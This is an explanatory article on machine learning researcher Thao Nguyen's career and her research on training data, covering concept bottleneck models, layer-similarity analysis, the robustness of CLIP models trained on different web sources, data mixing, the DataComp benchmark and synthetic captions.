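# Thao Nguyen: career and research on training data for machine learning

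## Who is Thao Nguyen, and how did she come to study training data?

Thao Nguyen is a machine learning researcher who studies which texts and images from the web a model should be trained on, and what to do with the rest. She earned a bachelor's degree in computer science at Stanford University in 2019 and a PhD at the University of Washington in 2026. Sewoong Oh, one of her two doctoral advisers, lists her among his former students as "now at Anthropic", the company that develops the Claude models. As of late November 2026, the listing does not include her job title, team or starting date.

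Several researchers are named Thao Nguyen. The one described here has used the address thaottn@cs.washington.edu on papers. Her handle is also thaottn on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. Her page there, *Thao Nguyen*, lists her as a member of DataComp, a project that compares ways of choosing training data.

### The basic terms

A large model's training begins with pretraining, the largest stage, in which it learns from a broad range of data. Most of that data comes from web crawls, in which programs copy billions of pages. Developers then extract the text, or the pictures with their captions. The quality varies widely. One page may be a careful explanation and the next a list of unrelated products, and many captions have little to do with their pictures.

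Developers address this through data curation, which means choosing, filtering, mixing and altering the data on which they train. They usually filter, using a program to score each item, for instance by how well a caption fits its image, and keeping only the items above a threshold. In her doctoral dissertation, *Data as Foundation*, Nguyen (2026) notes that some pipelines discard up to 99% of the raw web text they start from.

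Much of her work concerns images paired with text, for which the standard model is CLIP, introduced by OpenAI in 2021. CLIP turns an image or a piece of text into a list of numbers, called a representation. Training makes the representations of a photograph and its caption more similar than those of mismatched pairs. The trained model can then sort photographs into categories without further training, by finding the category name whose representation is most similar to the photograph's. Researchers usually test this on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Its widely used 2012 training set contains 1.2 million images, while the largest web collections contain billions.

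A good score on ImageNet can be misleading, because a model that recognises photographs of violins may fail on drawings of them. A systematic difference like this between two datasets is called a distribution shift, and a model that stays accurate despite the shift is robust to it. Her later papers also discuss synthetic data, which is training data that a model has written or altered, such as a caption that a captioning model writes to replace a useless one.

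### Stanford

Nguyen started research as a second-year student, when Daniel Kang and Peter Bailis took her into Bailis's group for a summer. In the acknowledgements to her dissertation, Nguyen recalls walking into a PhD defence by mistake, thinking it was a lab meeting. Bailis sat down next to her and said "that could be you one day". She writes that she laughed it off, but by the end of the summer she knew she wanted to stay in the field.

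She then worked with Anand Avati and Pang Wei Koh, whom she credits with teaching her how research works. The earliest paper Nguyen lists on her website is a 2018 study with Avati and others on predicting hospital inpatients' discharge priorities from their electronic records. She also spent a summer at Two Sigma, an investment firm.

The project with Koh became her first widely known paper, *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020), which addressed a practical difficulty with image classifiers. An ordinary neural network grades the severity of arthritis directly from a knee x-ray. If a radiologist thinks the grade is wrong because the network apparently mistook a flaw in the picture for a bone spur, the radiologist has no way to correct that mistake.

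Their remedy splits the network in two. The first part, *g*, takes the image *x* and predicts a short list of concepts that people have named in advance, such as bone spurs or a narrowed joint space. The second part, *f*, predicts the grade from those concepts alone, so the output is *f*(*g*(*x*)). Since *f* has no other access to the image, anyone who overwrites a concept value can immediately see what the grade would have been. Researchers can adapt almost any existing network by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and adding a penalty during training for getting the concepts wrong.

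Koh and Nguyen's team tried this on 36,369 examples from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a collection of clinical data on people at risk of the disease. Radiologists had already marked ten concepts for each x-ray, along with the grade, which ran from 0 to 3. Predicting the concepts first did not reduce accuracy. The best bottleneck models had a typical error (root mean square) of 0.418 grade points, against 0.441 for the ordinary network. The team also simulated an expert's corrections by replacing predicted concept values with the true ones. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

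No radiologist used the model, and the authors say that they would need proper human studies to make a firm claim about how human and machine perform together. The gain also depends on how the model is trained. When the team weighted the grade far more heavily than the concepts, the units in the middle layer drifted away from the concepts they were supposed to represent, and correcting them made the predictions slightly worse. The method also requires somebody to label every concept in the training set.

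A second experiment in the same paper is closer to Nguyen's later work. The team cut birds out of photographs and pasted each species onto its own kind of scenery, so that one species might always appear against a forest path. For the test images, they shuffled the pairings. An ordinary network, which had evidently learned the scenery along with the bird, misidentified 62.7% of these images, while the better bottleneck models misidentified 48.2%. On the original photographs, the ordinary network had been more accurate, with 17.5% errors against 19.9% for the best bottleneck model. Which model was more accurate therefore depended on how the training data related to the test data. The team calls this a toy experiment and does not expect an arbitrary list of concepts to give the same protection.

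### Two years at Google

From October 2019 to September 2021, Nguyen was an AI Resident at Google Brain, then one of Google's main AI research groups. With her mentors, Maithra Raghu and Simon Kornblith, she studied what happens inside a neural network when engineers make it bigger. Two simple ways to do this are adding layers (depth) and adding channels to each layer (width), and both tend to raise accuracy. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2020) went beyond accuracy to examine the representations that networks form between input and output.

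Comparing two layers is awkward, since they may have different numbers of units and nothing says which unit in one corresponds to which in the other. The team used a measure by the name of centered kernel alignment, or CKA, which gets round the problem by comparing images instead of units. Show both layers the same *m* images. For the first layer, fill in an *m*-by-*m* table, *K*, of how similar it makes each pair of images; do the same for the second layer to get *L*. Subtract the row and column averages from each table. The similarity of the two layers is then

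$$\mathrm{CKA}(K,L)=\frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,K)\,\mathrm{HSIC}(L,L)}}$$

where HSIC multiplies two tables entry by entry and adds up the results, apart from a constant factor. The score runs from 0 to 1. It comes out high when two layers agree about which images resemble each other. Holding the responses to a whole dataset in memory is impractical for large networks, so Nguyen and her co-authors worked out a version that averages over batches of 256 images and proved that it converges to the same value.

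They applied it to ResNets, a common family of image networks, and plotted the similarity of every layer to every other. The plot looked like a checkerboard for small networks, but for wide or deep ones it showed a large bright square where many consecutive layers had nearly identical representations. They named this the block structure. When they trained the same architectures on less data, it appeared in narrower networks too, so it depends on the model's size relative to its training set.

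Inside the block, a single direction of variation among the images (the first principal component) accounted for most of the differences, and each layer passed it to the next. Much of the block seems redundant, since the team could delete parts of it with little loss of accuracy. But the block also differed between training runs. Two copies of the same large network, trained from different random starting points, were similar outside the block but had little in common within it.

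Wide and deep networks also made different mistakes, even when their overall accuracy was equal. On ImageNet, their accuracy differed by a statistically significant amount in 419 of the 1,000 categories. The wide networks did slightly better on structures and geological formations (74.9% against 74.6%), and the deep ones did slightly better on consumer goods (72.4% against 72.1%). These 0.3-point gaps are too small to guide the choice of a network, but they are evidence that two models with the same overall accuracy can have learned different things.

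In *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) found that the single direction the layers kept passing along came from a small group of "dominant datapoints", images that share some simple feature such as a background colour. These images had blue backgrounds in one training run and white backgrounds in another, which explains why the blocks of two runs fail to match. When the team left the most dominant 10% of images out of the analysis, the block vanished in all three runs they examined. Varying the colours of the training images also weakened the block, so much of the explanation for it lay in the data rather than the architecture.

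Two other projects from the residency were about reliable learning more broadly. *Robust and Private Learning of Halfspaces* (Ghazi, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), which Nguyen wrote with three co-authors, studies the simplest kind of classifier, which divides points by a flat boundary. It proves that when a learner must both protect the privacy of individual records, under the strictest definition of privacy, and withstand small hostile changes to its inputs, the number of examples it needs grows with the number of dimensions of the data. For either requirement alone, about $1/\gamma^2$ examples are enough, where $\gamma$ is the margin between the points and the boundary.

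The other project dealt with spurious correlations, accidental patterns such as the link between the birds and the scenery behind them. In the workshop paper *Avoiding Spurious Correlations* (2021), Nguyen, Nagarajan, Neyshabur and Hanie Sedghi found weaknesses in the usual defences. Some methods rely on labels that sort the training images into groups, but in the standard benchmarks those labels miss part of the correlation. Methods without group labels still need a validation set for choosing the final model, and researchers tend to build that set on assumptions about the distribution shift that nobody could make in practice.

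### The PhD in Washington

Nguyen writes that both of her doctoral advisers encouraged her to work on data curation when she arrived at the University of Washington, and that what "began as a suggestion" grew into a passion. Oh took her on although her interests were fairly far from those of the rest of his group. The other adviser, Ludwig Schmidt, shaped the direction of her research and, she says, introduced her to many of her collaborators.

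Schmidt's group contributed to LAION-5B, a public collection of five billion image-text pairs, and to OpenCLIP, an open implementation of CLIP, according to the *Ludwig Schmidt* page at Stanford University, where he is now an assistant professor. OpenAI did not release the training set of the original CLIP, and Google did not release those of comparable models. Public data and code let Nguyen train CLIP models from scratch on sources she chose, and she used this method in her first large doctoral study.

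She also did research in industry during her studies. From June to December 2022 she was a student researcher at Google, again working with Kornblith. They published two papers together the following year, including one on making captioning models write more specific captions. In 2023 she joined a mentorship programme that the university runs with Meta, and that September she became a visiting researcher at Meta's AI research division, working with Luke Zettlemoyer and Xian Li. The later studies in her dissertation needed a lot of computing power, and Nguyen thanks Li in particular for securing it.

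Nguyen helped to run a workshop on computer vision datasets at the ICCV conference in 2023 and one on data-centric machine learning at ICML in 2024. That year, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) also picked her for Rising Stars, its programme for young researchers in electrical engineering and computer science.

She completed the dissertation in 2026. Oh and Schmidt co-chaired the reading committee, and its third member was Zettlemoyer, whom she calls her "unofficial PhD advisor".

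### What the dissertation argues

*Data as Foundation* starts from the complaint that most developers of leading models do not disclose what they train on or how they select it, so outsiders cannot reproduce their results. Even a published recipe is tied to a particular model and training setup, so nobody can tell how much of the model's success is due to the data. Nguyen wants curation to become a science, with controlled comparisons in which only the data changes.

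Her research on training data consists mainly of four papers, each addressing a problem left by the one before. She first found that mixing web sources indiscriminately can make a model less robust than training on the best source alone, so more data is not necessarily better. Researchers were filtering out poor-quality data, but she then showed that popular image-text filters discard non-English material that would have improved results, even on English-language tests. In the last two papers, she tries to recover data that filters reject, first by using a model to write new captions for badly described images and then by using a language model to rewrite discarded web pages.

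From this sequence she concludes that diversity is a "first-order principle" of curation. She means that developers should deliberately choose how varied their data will be, including in language and culture, rather than accept whatever variety is left after filtering. This is in slight tension with her first study, which she presents as establishing quality as a first principle. Every filter that raises average quality by some measure also narrows the pool, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade quality against diversity. Nguyen replies that the two are "deeply intertwined" because a filter's score reflects the benchmarks its designers had in mind, so some of what it marks as low quality is only unfamiliar. Her argument is persuasive for the non-English captions, which improved test results. It is harder to apply as a general rule because diversity has no agreed measure. Nguyen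 herself counts distinct nouns and word sequences in one study and compares whole distributions of text in another.

In the research statement on MIT's *Thao Nguyen* page, Nguyen also says that she always advocates using human-written and model-written data together, because they complement each other. She grants that model-written text can be better than what paid annotators produce, and that it has become the default for some purposes, such as teaching models to follow instructions. She wants to keep human-written data for its variety, having found that model-written captions, though they may be cleaner, are less diverse than the captions people put on the web. In her dissertation, she adds that the balance depends on scale. In her largest caption experiments, mixing in model-written text brought shrinking gains or none.

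She takes no position on AI risk and governance on her website, in the MIT statement, or in the opening and closing chapters of the dissertation. The nearest thing is a remark in the 2020 paper on halfspaces that privacy and robustness are "at the core of AI ethics and safety".

The dissertation ends with three lines of research that she hopes to pursue. One is data mixing, or how much of each source to include in the training set. Researchers commonly train many small models on different mixtures and use the best mixture for the large model, but later research has found that a mixture that suits a small model may not suit a larger one. Nguyen calls for methods whose results hold across model sizes. She adds that researchers have studied mixing far less for models that take in images as well as text, where the data sources (captioned pictures, plain text, and pages that combine the two) differ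 in kind.

She also wants to know what happens when pretraining includes skill-based data, which teaches a model how to carry out tasks. Developers used to save this data for post-training, the later stages that refine a pretrained model, but they have been steadily moving it earlier as more of it becomes available. She hopes that a model trained on it early will absorb the procedures more deeply than one that has them "patched in" at the end, though she presents this as a conjecture to test.

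The last proposal is to design pretraining and post-training data together. Earlier studies suggest that pretraining data limits how much a model can gain from post-training, and that mistakes made in pretraining are hard to fix in post-training. A developer who judges a pretraining set only by how the model performs before post-training may therefore choose the wrong set.

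## Does adding more web data make image-text models more robust?

OpenAI's original CLIP was much better than earlier classifiers at recognising drawings, sculptures and objects in odd positions. In 2022 Alex Fang and colleagues traced most of this robustness to CLIP's training data, but they compared only two datasets, so it remained unclear whether developers should simply gather more data from more sources. Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues tested this in *Quality Not Quantity* (2022), and Nguyen's warning against mixing sources indiscriminately is based on those experiments.

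### Six sources and four tests

The team assembled captioned images from six places on the web.

| Source | Origin | Image-text pairs |
|---|---|---|
| YFCC | Flickr | 14.8 million |
| LAION | Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages | 15.5 million |
| Conceptual Captions | Unspecified web pages | 9.6 million |
| RedCaps | 350 hand-picked Reddit forums | 11.9 million |
| Shutterstock | The stock-photo site | 15.5 million |
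| WIT | Wikipedia, English captions only | 5.0 million |

They trained CLIP models from scratch on each source, using a ResNet-50 (a mid-sized image network) to process the images. They varied the amount of data and the length of training to get both weak and strong models from each source. They measured accuracy on ImageNet and on four test sets that show ImageNet's categories differently. ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs collected by closely following ImageNet's original procedure. ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions, ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches, and ObjectNet shows objects rotated, from unusual viewpoints or against unexpected backgrounds.

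Accuracy on sketches alone is a poor measure of robustness, since a model that is better at photographs is usually better at sketches too. Rohan Taori and colleagues addressed this in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), for which they assembled 204 ImageNet models. Plot each model's accuracy on ImageNet against its accuracy on a shifted test, with the axes suitably stretched, and models with the same training data fall close to a line. Effective robustness is the amount by which a model beats the line for ordinary ImageNet-trained models:

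$$\text{effective robustness}(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{reference}}(f)\big)$$

Here $\beta$ converts a model's accuracy on ImageNet, the reference test, into the accuracy that the line predicts on the shifted test. If models that score 60% on ImageNet usually score 25% on sketches, a model that scores 60% on ImageNet and 40% on sketches has an effective robustness of 15 points.

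This is useful for comparing datasets because changing a network's architecture, training algorithm or number of training examples usually moves the network along its line, while changing the source of the data can move it to a different line.

All six sources produced the same line on ImageNet-V2, but they differed on the other tests, and none led on all of them. Shutterstock did best on sketches and RedCaps on ObjectNet, while LAION, Conceptual Captions and Shutterstock were well ahead of the rest on ImageNet-R. Wikipedia's captions, though carefully edited, did not reliably beat sources with minimal filtering.

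### Mixing the sources

The team trained models on 7.5 million pairs from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION, which kept the total at 15 million, and the mixture's line fell between the lines of the two sources. Using all 30 million pairs gave almost the same line. When the team varied the proportions but kept the total at 15 million, the line moved smoothly from one source's position to the other's. A mixture of all six sources, with 2.7 million pairs from each, was less robust than the best single source for each shift. The pattern also appeared in ordinary image classifiers when the team mixed two small labelled datasets, CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10.

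They also tried combining models instead of data, by training one CLIP model per source and averaging the scores that the models gave to each category. When the models were weighted equally, their combined results fell on the same line as a single model trained on an equal mixture of the data. This worked for two sources and for six. Averaging a model trained on both YFCC and LAION with a Conceptual Captions model also predicted the line for all three sources together. A developer who finds a new source can therefore train one model on it and estimate the robustness of the enlarged dataset without training on everything again. Nguyen and colleagues recommended testing each candidate source separately, on several shifts, and using more data from the better ones.

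### Why a mixture falls in between

The team reproduced the pattern in a mathematical model simple enough to solve. Each example belongs to one of two classes, $y=+1$ or $y=-1$, and has the form $x=y\theta+\text{noise}$, so the vector $\theta$ gives the direction that separates the classes in the training data. The reference test uses $\theta_1$ in place of $\theta$, and the shifted test uses $\theta_2$. The numbers $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ measure each test's signal strength relative to its noise (their squares are the signal-to-noise ratios). The classifier is linear and estimates $\theta$, for instance by averaging $y_i x_i$ over the training examples.

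The probit transform, $\Phi^{-1}$, converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84.1% becomes 1. When the examples and the dimensions of the data are both numerous, the two accuracies satisfy

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_2)\approx s\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_1),\qquad s=\frac{\rho_2\cos(\theta,\theta_2)}{\rho_1\cos(\theta,\theta_1)}$$

The fraction $s$ is the slope of the line. Each cosine measures how closely the training direction matches a test's direction, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The number of training examples and the choice of algorithm scale both sides by the same factor, so the slope depends only on the training distribution and the two tests.

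Suppose two sources have equal size and noise, vectors of length 1, and $\rho_1=\rho_2$. Source A has a cosine of 0.8 with the reference test and 0.4 with the shifted test, which gives a slope of 0.5. Source B has a cosine of 0.6 with both, which gives a slope of 1. A classifier trained on an equal mixture learns the average of the two vectors. Its match with the reference test is proportional to (0.8 + 0.6)/2 = 0.7 and its match with the shifted test to (0.4 + 0.6)/2 = 0.5, so the slope is 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. If classifiers trained on A, B and the mixture all score 84.1% on the reference test, they score about 69%, 84% and 76%, respectively, on the shifted test.

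The result also holds for other proportions, because the slope changes in only one direction as the averaged vector moves from A's position to B's. Every mixture's slope therefore lies between those of its two sources.

Nguyen and colleagues analyze filtering in the same way. LAION's makers had kept only the pairs whose image and caption had a similarity of at least 0.3 according to the original CLIP. In their analysis, Nguyen and colleagues assume that the noise is Gaussian and equally strong in every direction. They also assume that the developer already has a model with a slope closer to 1 than training on the unfiltered data would give, and that an example's chance of being kept never falls as its agreement with that model rises. Filtering then in effect adds some of the existing model's vector to the data's own. On average, the new classifier is more robust than one trained on the unfiltered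 data and at most as robust as the existing model. Nobody had checked whether the original CLIP was more robust than a model trained on unfiltered Common Crawl, so the team offered this only as a candidate explanation for LAION's success.

### Robustness and accuracy

Extra data can make a model more accurate even when it lowers the slope. In the same theory, doubling the number of examples multiplies both probit values by $\sqrt{2}$, provided that noise in the training data is the main source of error. Suppose source B alone gives 84.1% on both tests. Adding an equal amount of A lowers the slope from 1 to 0.71, but accuracy rises to about 95% on the reference test and 88% on the shifted one. If a fixed budget forces the developer to replace half of B with A instead, accuracy on the shifted test falls from 84.1% to about 80%. Dilution therefore hurts most when more data is available than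 anyone can train on, which was the situation the team had in mind.

A poor source can also have a high slope. One with cosines of 0.3 and 0.3 has a slope of 1, like B, but gives worse results than B on both tests with the same amount of data.

The experiments were small even for 2022. The original CLIP trained on 400 million pairs, and *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) describes a collection more than 6,000 times as large as the biggest source in these experiments. Nguyen and colleagues point out that one full-scale run took OpenAI 18 days on 592 graphics processors, and they argue that effective robustness does not depend on scale. They cite earlier experiments in which models trained on only 1% of a dataset fell on the same line as models trained on all of it. Those experiments are reasonable evidence for the position of each source's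 line. They also cite the OpenCLIP project's observation that models trained on 15 million pairs or fewer share a line with OpenAI's. This is less convincing, because their own sources produced different lines on three of the four shifts, and those lines cannot all match OpenAI's.

### After fine-tuning

The 2022 experiments used CLIP models straight after pretraining. Developers often then fine-tune a model, which means training it further on data for one task. Nguyen studied fine-tuned models as joint first author of *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* (Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023). They concluded that the quantity of pretraining data mattered most for robustness after fine-tuning, which sounds like the reverse of the earlier paper's title.

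They pretrained image classifiers on different datasets and then fine-tuned them on iWildCam, a set of about 130,000 photographs of 182 species from automatic wildlife cameras. The reference test used photographs taken by the same cameras on other days, and the shifted test used photographs from cameras elsewhere. Pretraining on 5,000 images gave about the same robustness as no pretraining. Pretraining on 25,000 images, about a fifth of the size of the fine-tuning set, clearly improved robustness, and larger sets improved it further.

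Most other properties of the data mattered little:

- Merging ImageNet's 1,000 categories into 232 lowered robustness slightly, and even five broad categories were much better than no pretraining.
- About 600,000 pictures of objects gave roughly the same robustness as 600,000 pictures of animals, although the final task was entirely about animals.
- With the total fixed at 60,000 or 300,000 images, it made no difference whether the team used more categories or more images of each.
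- At 150,000 images, pictures from the generator Stable Diffusion matched real photographs, while computer-drawn fractals did much worse. At a million, the generated pictures fell slightly behind.

The two papers measure different models, so they do not contradict each other. A CLIP model used straight after pretraining has learned only from its pretraining source. Fine-tuning trains every model on the same wildlife photographs, which can even out earlier differences. CLIP models pretrained on YFCC and LAION had separate lines on ImageNet-R and sketches in 2022, but fell on one line after fine-tuning on iWildCam. So did OpenAI's models, pretrained on 400 million pairs, and classifiers pretrained on ImageNet, a far smaller dataset. On this task, the benefit of more pretraining data had apparently levelled off well before web scale.

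For a developer who plans to fine-tune, this weakens the 2022 advice to compare sources for robustness, but the evidence comes mainly from one task, iWildCam. Ramanujan and colleagues chose it because earlier work had found an unusually large benefit from pretraining there. They note that a satellite-image task shows no such benefit, and that in another benchmark the benefit appears for only some pairs of image styles.

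### Later tests of CLIP's robustness

Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) made the first serious challenge to the measure in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, which Nguyen's adviser Schmidt co-wrote. They pointed out that ImageNet is a natural reference for models trained on ImageNet but not for models trained on YFCC's Flickr images. YFCC models looked more robust than ImageNet models when ImageNet was the reference, but the ranking reversed when the reference test was drawn from YFCC.

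They instead predicted accuracy on shifted data from two reference tests, one for each training set. The average effective robustness of YFCC models then fell from 2.59 points to 0.77, and that of LAION models from 5.96 to zero. Under the slope formula, a source that resembles ImageNet less has a higher slope, which can explain these drops. The correction may go too far, because a test drawn from LAION shares LAION's mix of picture styles, and controlling for it can remove some of LAION's advantage. At equal ImageNet accuracy, LAION models still recognise far more sketches than ImageNet models do, and the dispute is over whether this is robustness or familiarity with sketches.

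Near-copies of the test images explained only a little of CLIP's robustness. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) combined ImageNet with a deduplicated set of 200 million LAION images, then removed 8.3 million images that were more similar to the test sketches than anything in ImageNet. Training without those images lowered accuracy on sketches from 50.2% to 44.8%, still far above the roughly 14% predicted by the trend for ImageNet-trained models. The team also found that training on 100 million of the LAION images worked about as well as training on all 200 million. That fits the title *Quality Not Quantity*, though they had chosen those images for their similarity to six of the standard tests.

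That training set still contained many less similar drawings. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to separate photographs from renditions and used it to build a training set of 57 million photographs. A CLIP model trained on this set scored 17.8% on cleaned-up rendition tests, while one trained on a random LAION sample of the same size scored 39.6%. Much of CLIP's apparent robustness to drawings therefore came from training on drawings.

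The same study extended Nguyen's work on mixing, because each of her sources had contained several styles. The mixture's effective robustness again fell between those of the two sources, but its accuracy results were more favourable. Replacing 13 million photographs with renditions raised accuracy on renditions to 40.8% and lowered accuracy on photographs by less than one point. A mixture with intermediate effective robustness can therefore be a very good choice for a developer who needs accuracy on both.

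Variety can also help with styles that are missing from the training data. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) added clip art, paintings and other styles to a set of photographs while keeping dataset sizes comparable. Accuracy on sketches rose from 19.5% to 30.1% with no sketches in training, though some of the added styles slightly lowered accuracy in other comparisons. Training on sketches of the tested categories gave 44.3%. Adding a missing style differs from pooling web collections that are already varied, so this result qualifies the 2022 finding but does not overturn it.

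ImageNet-C, a standard test of damaged images, has also become dated. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) found in *LAION-C* that web-scale datasets already contain most of ImageNet-C's blurs and compression faults, and they designed six new distortions to replace them.

### Choosing a mixture since 2022

Recent work on mixing data sources mostly concerns language models, so it offers parallels to Nguyen's result more than direct tests of it. Several studies have found that using everything is a poor default. *OpenThoughts* (2025) reports that training on the two best sources of coding questions gave accuracy 5% higher than training on sixteen. In *Merge to Mix* (2025), choosing the largest possible mixture for fine-tuning also worked badly. In *A helps B while B hurts A* (2026), accuracy rose on average as mixtures included more sources, but the study's rule selected mixtures with fewer than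 all seven. On neuroscience critiques, the selected mixture gave twice the accuracy of an equal mixture.

Some developers now follow a procedure similar to the one Nguyen recommended. For *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a collection of openly licensed text, developers trained a separate language model on each sufficiently large source before deciding how much of it to use. Others fit a formula to the results of small training runs and use it to calculate a mixture. Models of 122 to 310 million parameters predicted text better when trained on the mixtures calculated in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) than when trained on equal mixtures.

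Averaging the outputs of separate models works less well as a substitute for training on the mixture. In chemical-screening experiments, *MixMin* (2025) found that retraining on the chosen mixture was significantly better than averaging the small models used to choose it. Nguyen's averages had predicted the position of a line, which is easier than matching a trained model's accuracy. Newer methods average the models' internal parameters instead. In *MergeMix* (2026), the merged models' scores rose and fell at the same proportions as the scores of models trained on the mixtures, but their overall level differed. According to *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026), the approximation holds only while training makes small changes to the parameters.

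Nguyen saw robustness change smoothly as the mix of data sources changed, but factual knowledge may not follow the same pattern. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a model with limited capacity does best by learning nothing from a small, fact-rich dataset until that dataset's share of the mixture passes a threshold.

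## What do image-text filters discard, and can it be used?

Nguyen's six-source study compared collections that others had assembled, so it showed little about what filters discard. Studying that requires the raw pool and a training procedure that stays the same while the data changes. *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023), which Nguyen co-authored, supplied both.

### A benchmark for datasets

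DataComp is a benchmark in which entrants compete to choose the best training set, whereas most machine learning benchmarks fix the data and compare models. Each entrant runs standard code that trains a CLIP model from scratch on their chosen data, with the same architecture, settings and amount of computation for everyone. The model is then evaluated without further training on 38 tests, including ImageNet, six shifted versions of it, satellite images and slides of tumour tissue. Some tests measure retrieval, which means finding the picture that matches a caption or vice versa.

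In the main track, entrants select from a pool of image-text pairs from Common Crawl. The organisers blurred faces and removed unsafe material and near-copies of test images, but otherwise left the pool nearly raw. A second track allows data from elsewhere. The competition has four scales, with pools of 12.8 million, 128 million, 1.28 billion and 12.8 billion pairs. The number of training examples, counting repeats, equals the pool size, so an entrant who keeps half the pool trains on every pair twice. One run takes about 4 GPU hours at the smallest scale and about 40,000 at the largest.

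According to the paper's list of contributions, Nguyen was one of eleven people who built the baseline filters, and she and Gabriel Ilharco built the baselines for outside data. The outside-data baselines drew on four collections from the six-source study. At the 1.28-billion scale, adding those collections to a filtered pool raised ImageNet accuracy by 4.3 points.

The best baseline filter combined two tests. One used OpenAI's CLIP to score how well each caption matched its image and kept the top 30%. The other kept only pairs with an English caption and an image that resembled ImageNet's training photographs. At the largest scale, this filter raised ImageNet accuracy from 72.3% to 79.2%, 3.7 points better than OpenAI's model of the same size. It also discarded almost nine-tenths of the pool, including everything it identified as non-English.

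### Writing new captions

An image-text filter evaluates an image and its caption together, so it discards good photographs that have useless captions. Web captions in the pool include "Image Not Found" and "image8.JPG". In *Improving Multimodal Datasets with Image Captioning*, Nguyen, Gadre and colleagues (2023) kept such photographs and replaced their captions.

They worked mainly with the pool of 128 million pairs. They scored every pair with OpenAI's CLIP and kept the top 30% with their web captions. They then used BLIP2, a captioning model, to describe the remaining images. For an image whose web caption was "image8.JPG", it produced "a large crowd of kids perform during a dance show". They scored these new pairs with CLIP too and kept those that met the same threshold. The final training set had about 38 million web captions and 45 million synthetic ones.

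The model trained on the mixture scored 31.7% on ImageNet, against 29.7% with DataComp's best filter at that scale. The average over the 38 tasks rose from 32.8% to 36.8%, and retrieval roughly doubled, from 18.2% to 38.0%. The retrieval figure averages two tests, Flickr and MS-COCO. BLIP2's captions may have given the new model an advantage on MS-COCO, because BLIP2 had been trained on that dataset's training images, but the gain on Flickr persisted at every scale.

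Two comparisons help to explain the ImageNet gain. Keeping the top 50% of web captions instead of the top 30% lowered accuracy from 27.3% to 25.4%, so the discarded images were useful only with new captions. Replacing the web captions of the top 30% with BLIP2's also lowered accuracy, to 26.1%, so good web captions were worth keeping, at least for ImageNet. The case for mixing is weaker on the 38-task average, where training on the best half of the BLIP2 captions alone gave 37.0%.

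BLIP2 was trained on 129 million image-text pairs, which DataComp does not count as part of the pool. Some of the gain may therefore come from BLIP2's training data.

Nguyen and colleagues explain their results as a trade-off between noise and diversity. A typical BLIP2 caption is longer than a web caption, mentions more of what is visible and matches its image better. But BLIP2's captions are more repetitive as a set, with fewer distinct three-word sequences than the same number of web captions. The new captions restore some of the variety that filtering removes, while adding little noise.

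### Why better captioners gave worse training data

Developers usually judge a captioning model by how closely its captions resemble ones people wrote for the same images. They often fine-tune the model on MS-COCO's human-written captions to improve that score. Fine-tuning BLIP2 this way raised its score on CIDEr, the standard measure, from 80.6 to 119.7. But CLIP models trained on the fine-tuned model's captions did worse on ImageNet than those trained on captions from the model before fine-tuning. The same happened with CoCa, another captioning model.

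| Captioning model | Distinct three-word sequences in a million captions | ImageNet | Flickr retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCa | 4.45 million | 32.1% | 39.5% |
| CoCa, fine-tuned | 1.81 million | 25.2% | 54.2% |
| BLIP2 | 2.72 million | 28.1% | 50.7% |
| BLIP2, fine-tuned | 1.97 million | 22.7% | 54.9% |
| BLIP, fine-tuned | 2.82 million | 20.7% | 49.8% |

For a photograph of trays of sweets in the paper, CoCa generated the caption "baklava, sweets, pastries", while the fine-tuned version generated "there are trays full of different types of food". A model that has to tell a thousand categories apart learns more from the first caption. The second is closer to the plain sentences in the retrieval tests, which probably explains why fine-tuning helped on those tests.

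The team suggested that fine-tuning hurt by reducing the captions' diversity. In her dissertation, Nguyen says more firmly that the diversity "translates directly into better pretraining data". The table only partly supports her, because the older BLIP model produced slightly more distinct sequences than BLIP2 but gave much lower ImageNet accuracy. ImageNet accuracy followed CLIP's measure of how well the captions fit their images more closely than it followed diversity.

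Training on unfiltered CoCa captions alone also gave slightly better results on ImageNet than the team's best mixture of web text and BLIP2 captions. The choice of captioner could therefore matter as much as the mixing method.

### Why the benefit shrank

At the 128-million scale, adding BLIP2 captions to the top 30% of web captions raised ImageNet accuracy by 4.4 points. At 1.28 billion, the same recipe added 2.0 points, from 57.8% to 59.8%. Synthetic captions alone fell behind at this larger scale, where the best half reached 52.6%.

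Nguyen and colleagues offer two hypotheses. One is that generated captions become more repetitive as their number grows. As they sampled more captions, the number of distinct nouns and three-word sequences grew more slowly for BLIP2 than for web text. The other is that image selection matters more in a larger pool, where better captions cannot make up for unhelpful images. DataComp's combined filter, which selects images as well as captions, scored 63.1% without synthetic text. Adding BLIP2 captions for images that passed the same selection raised this to 64.3%.

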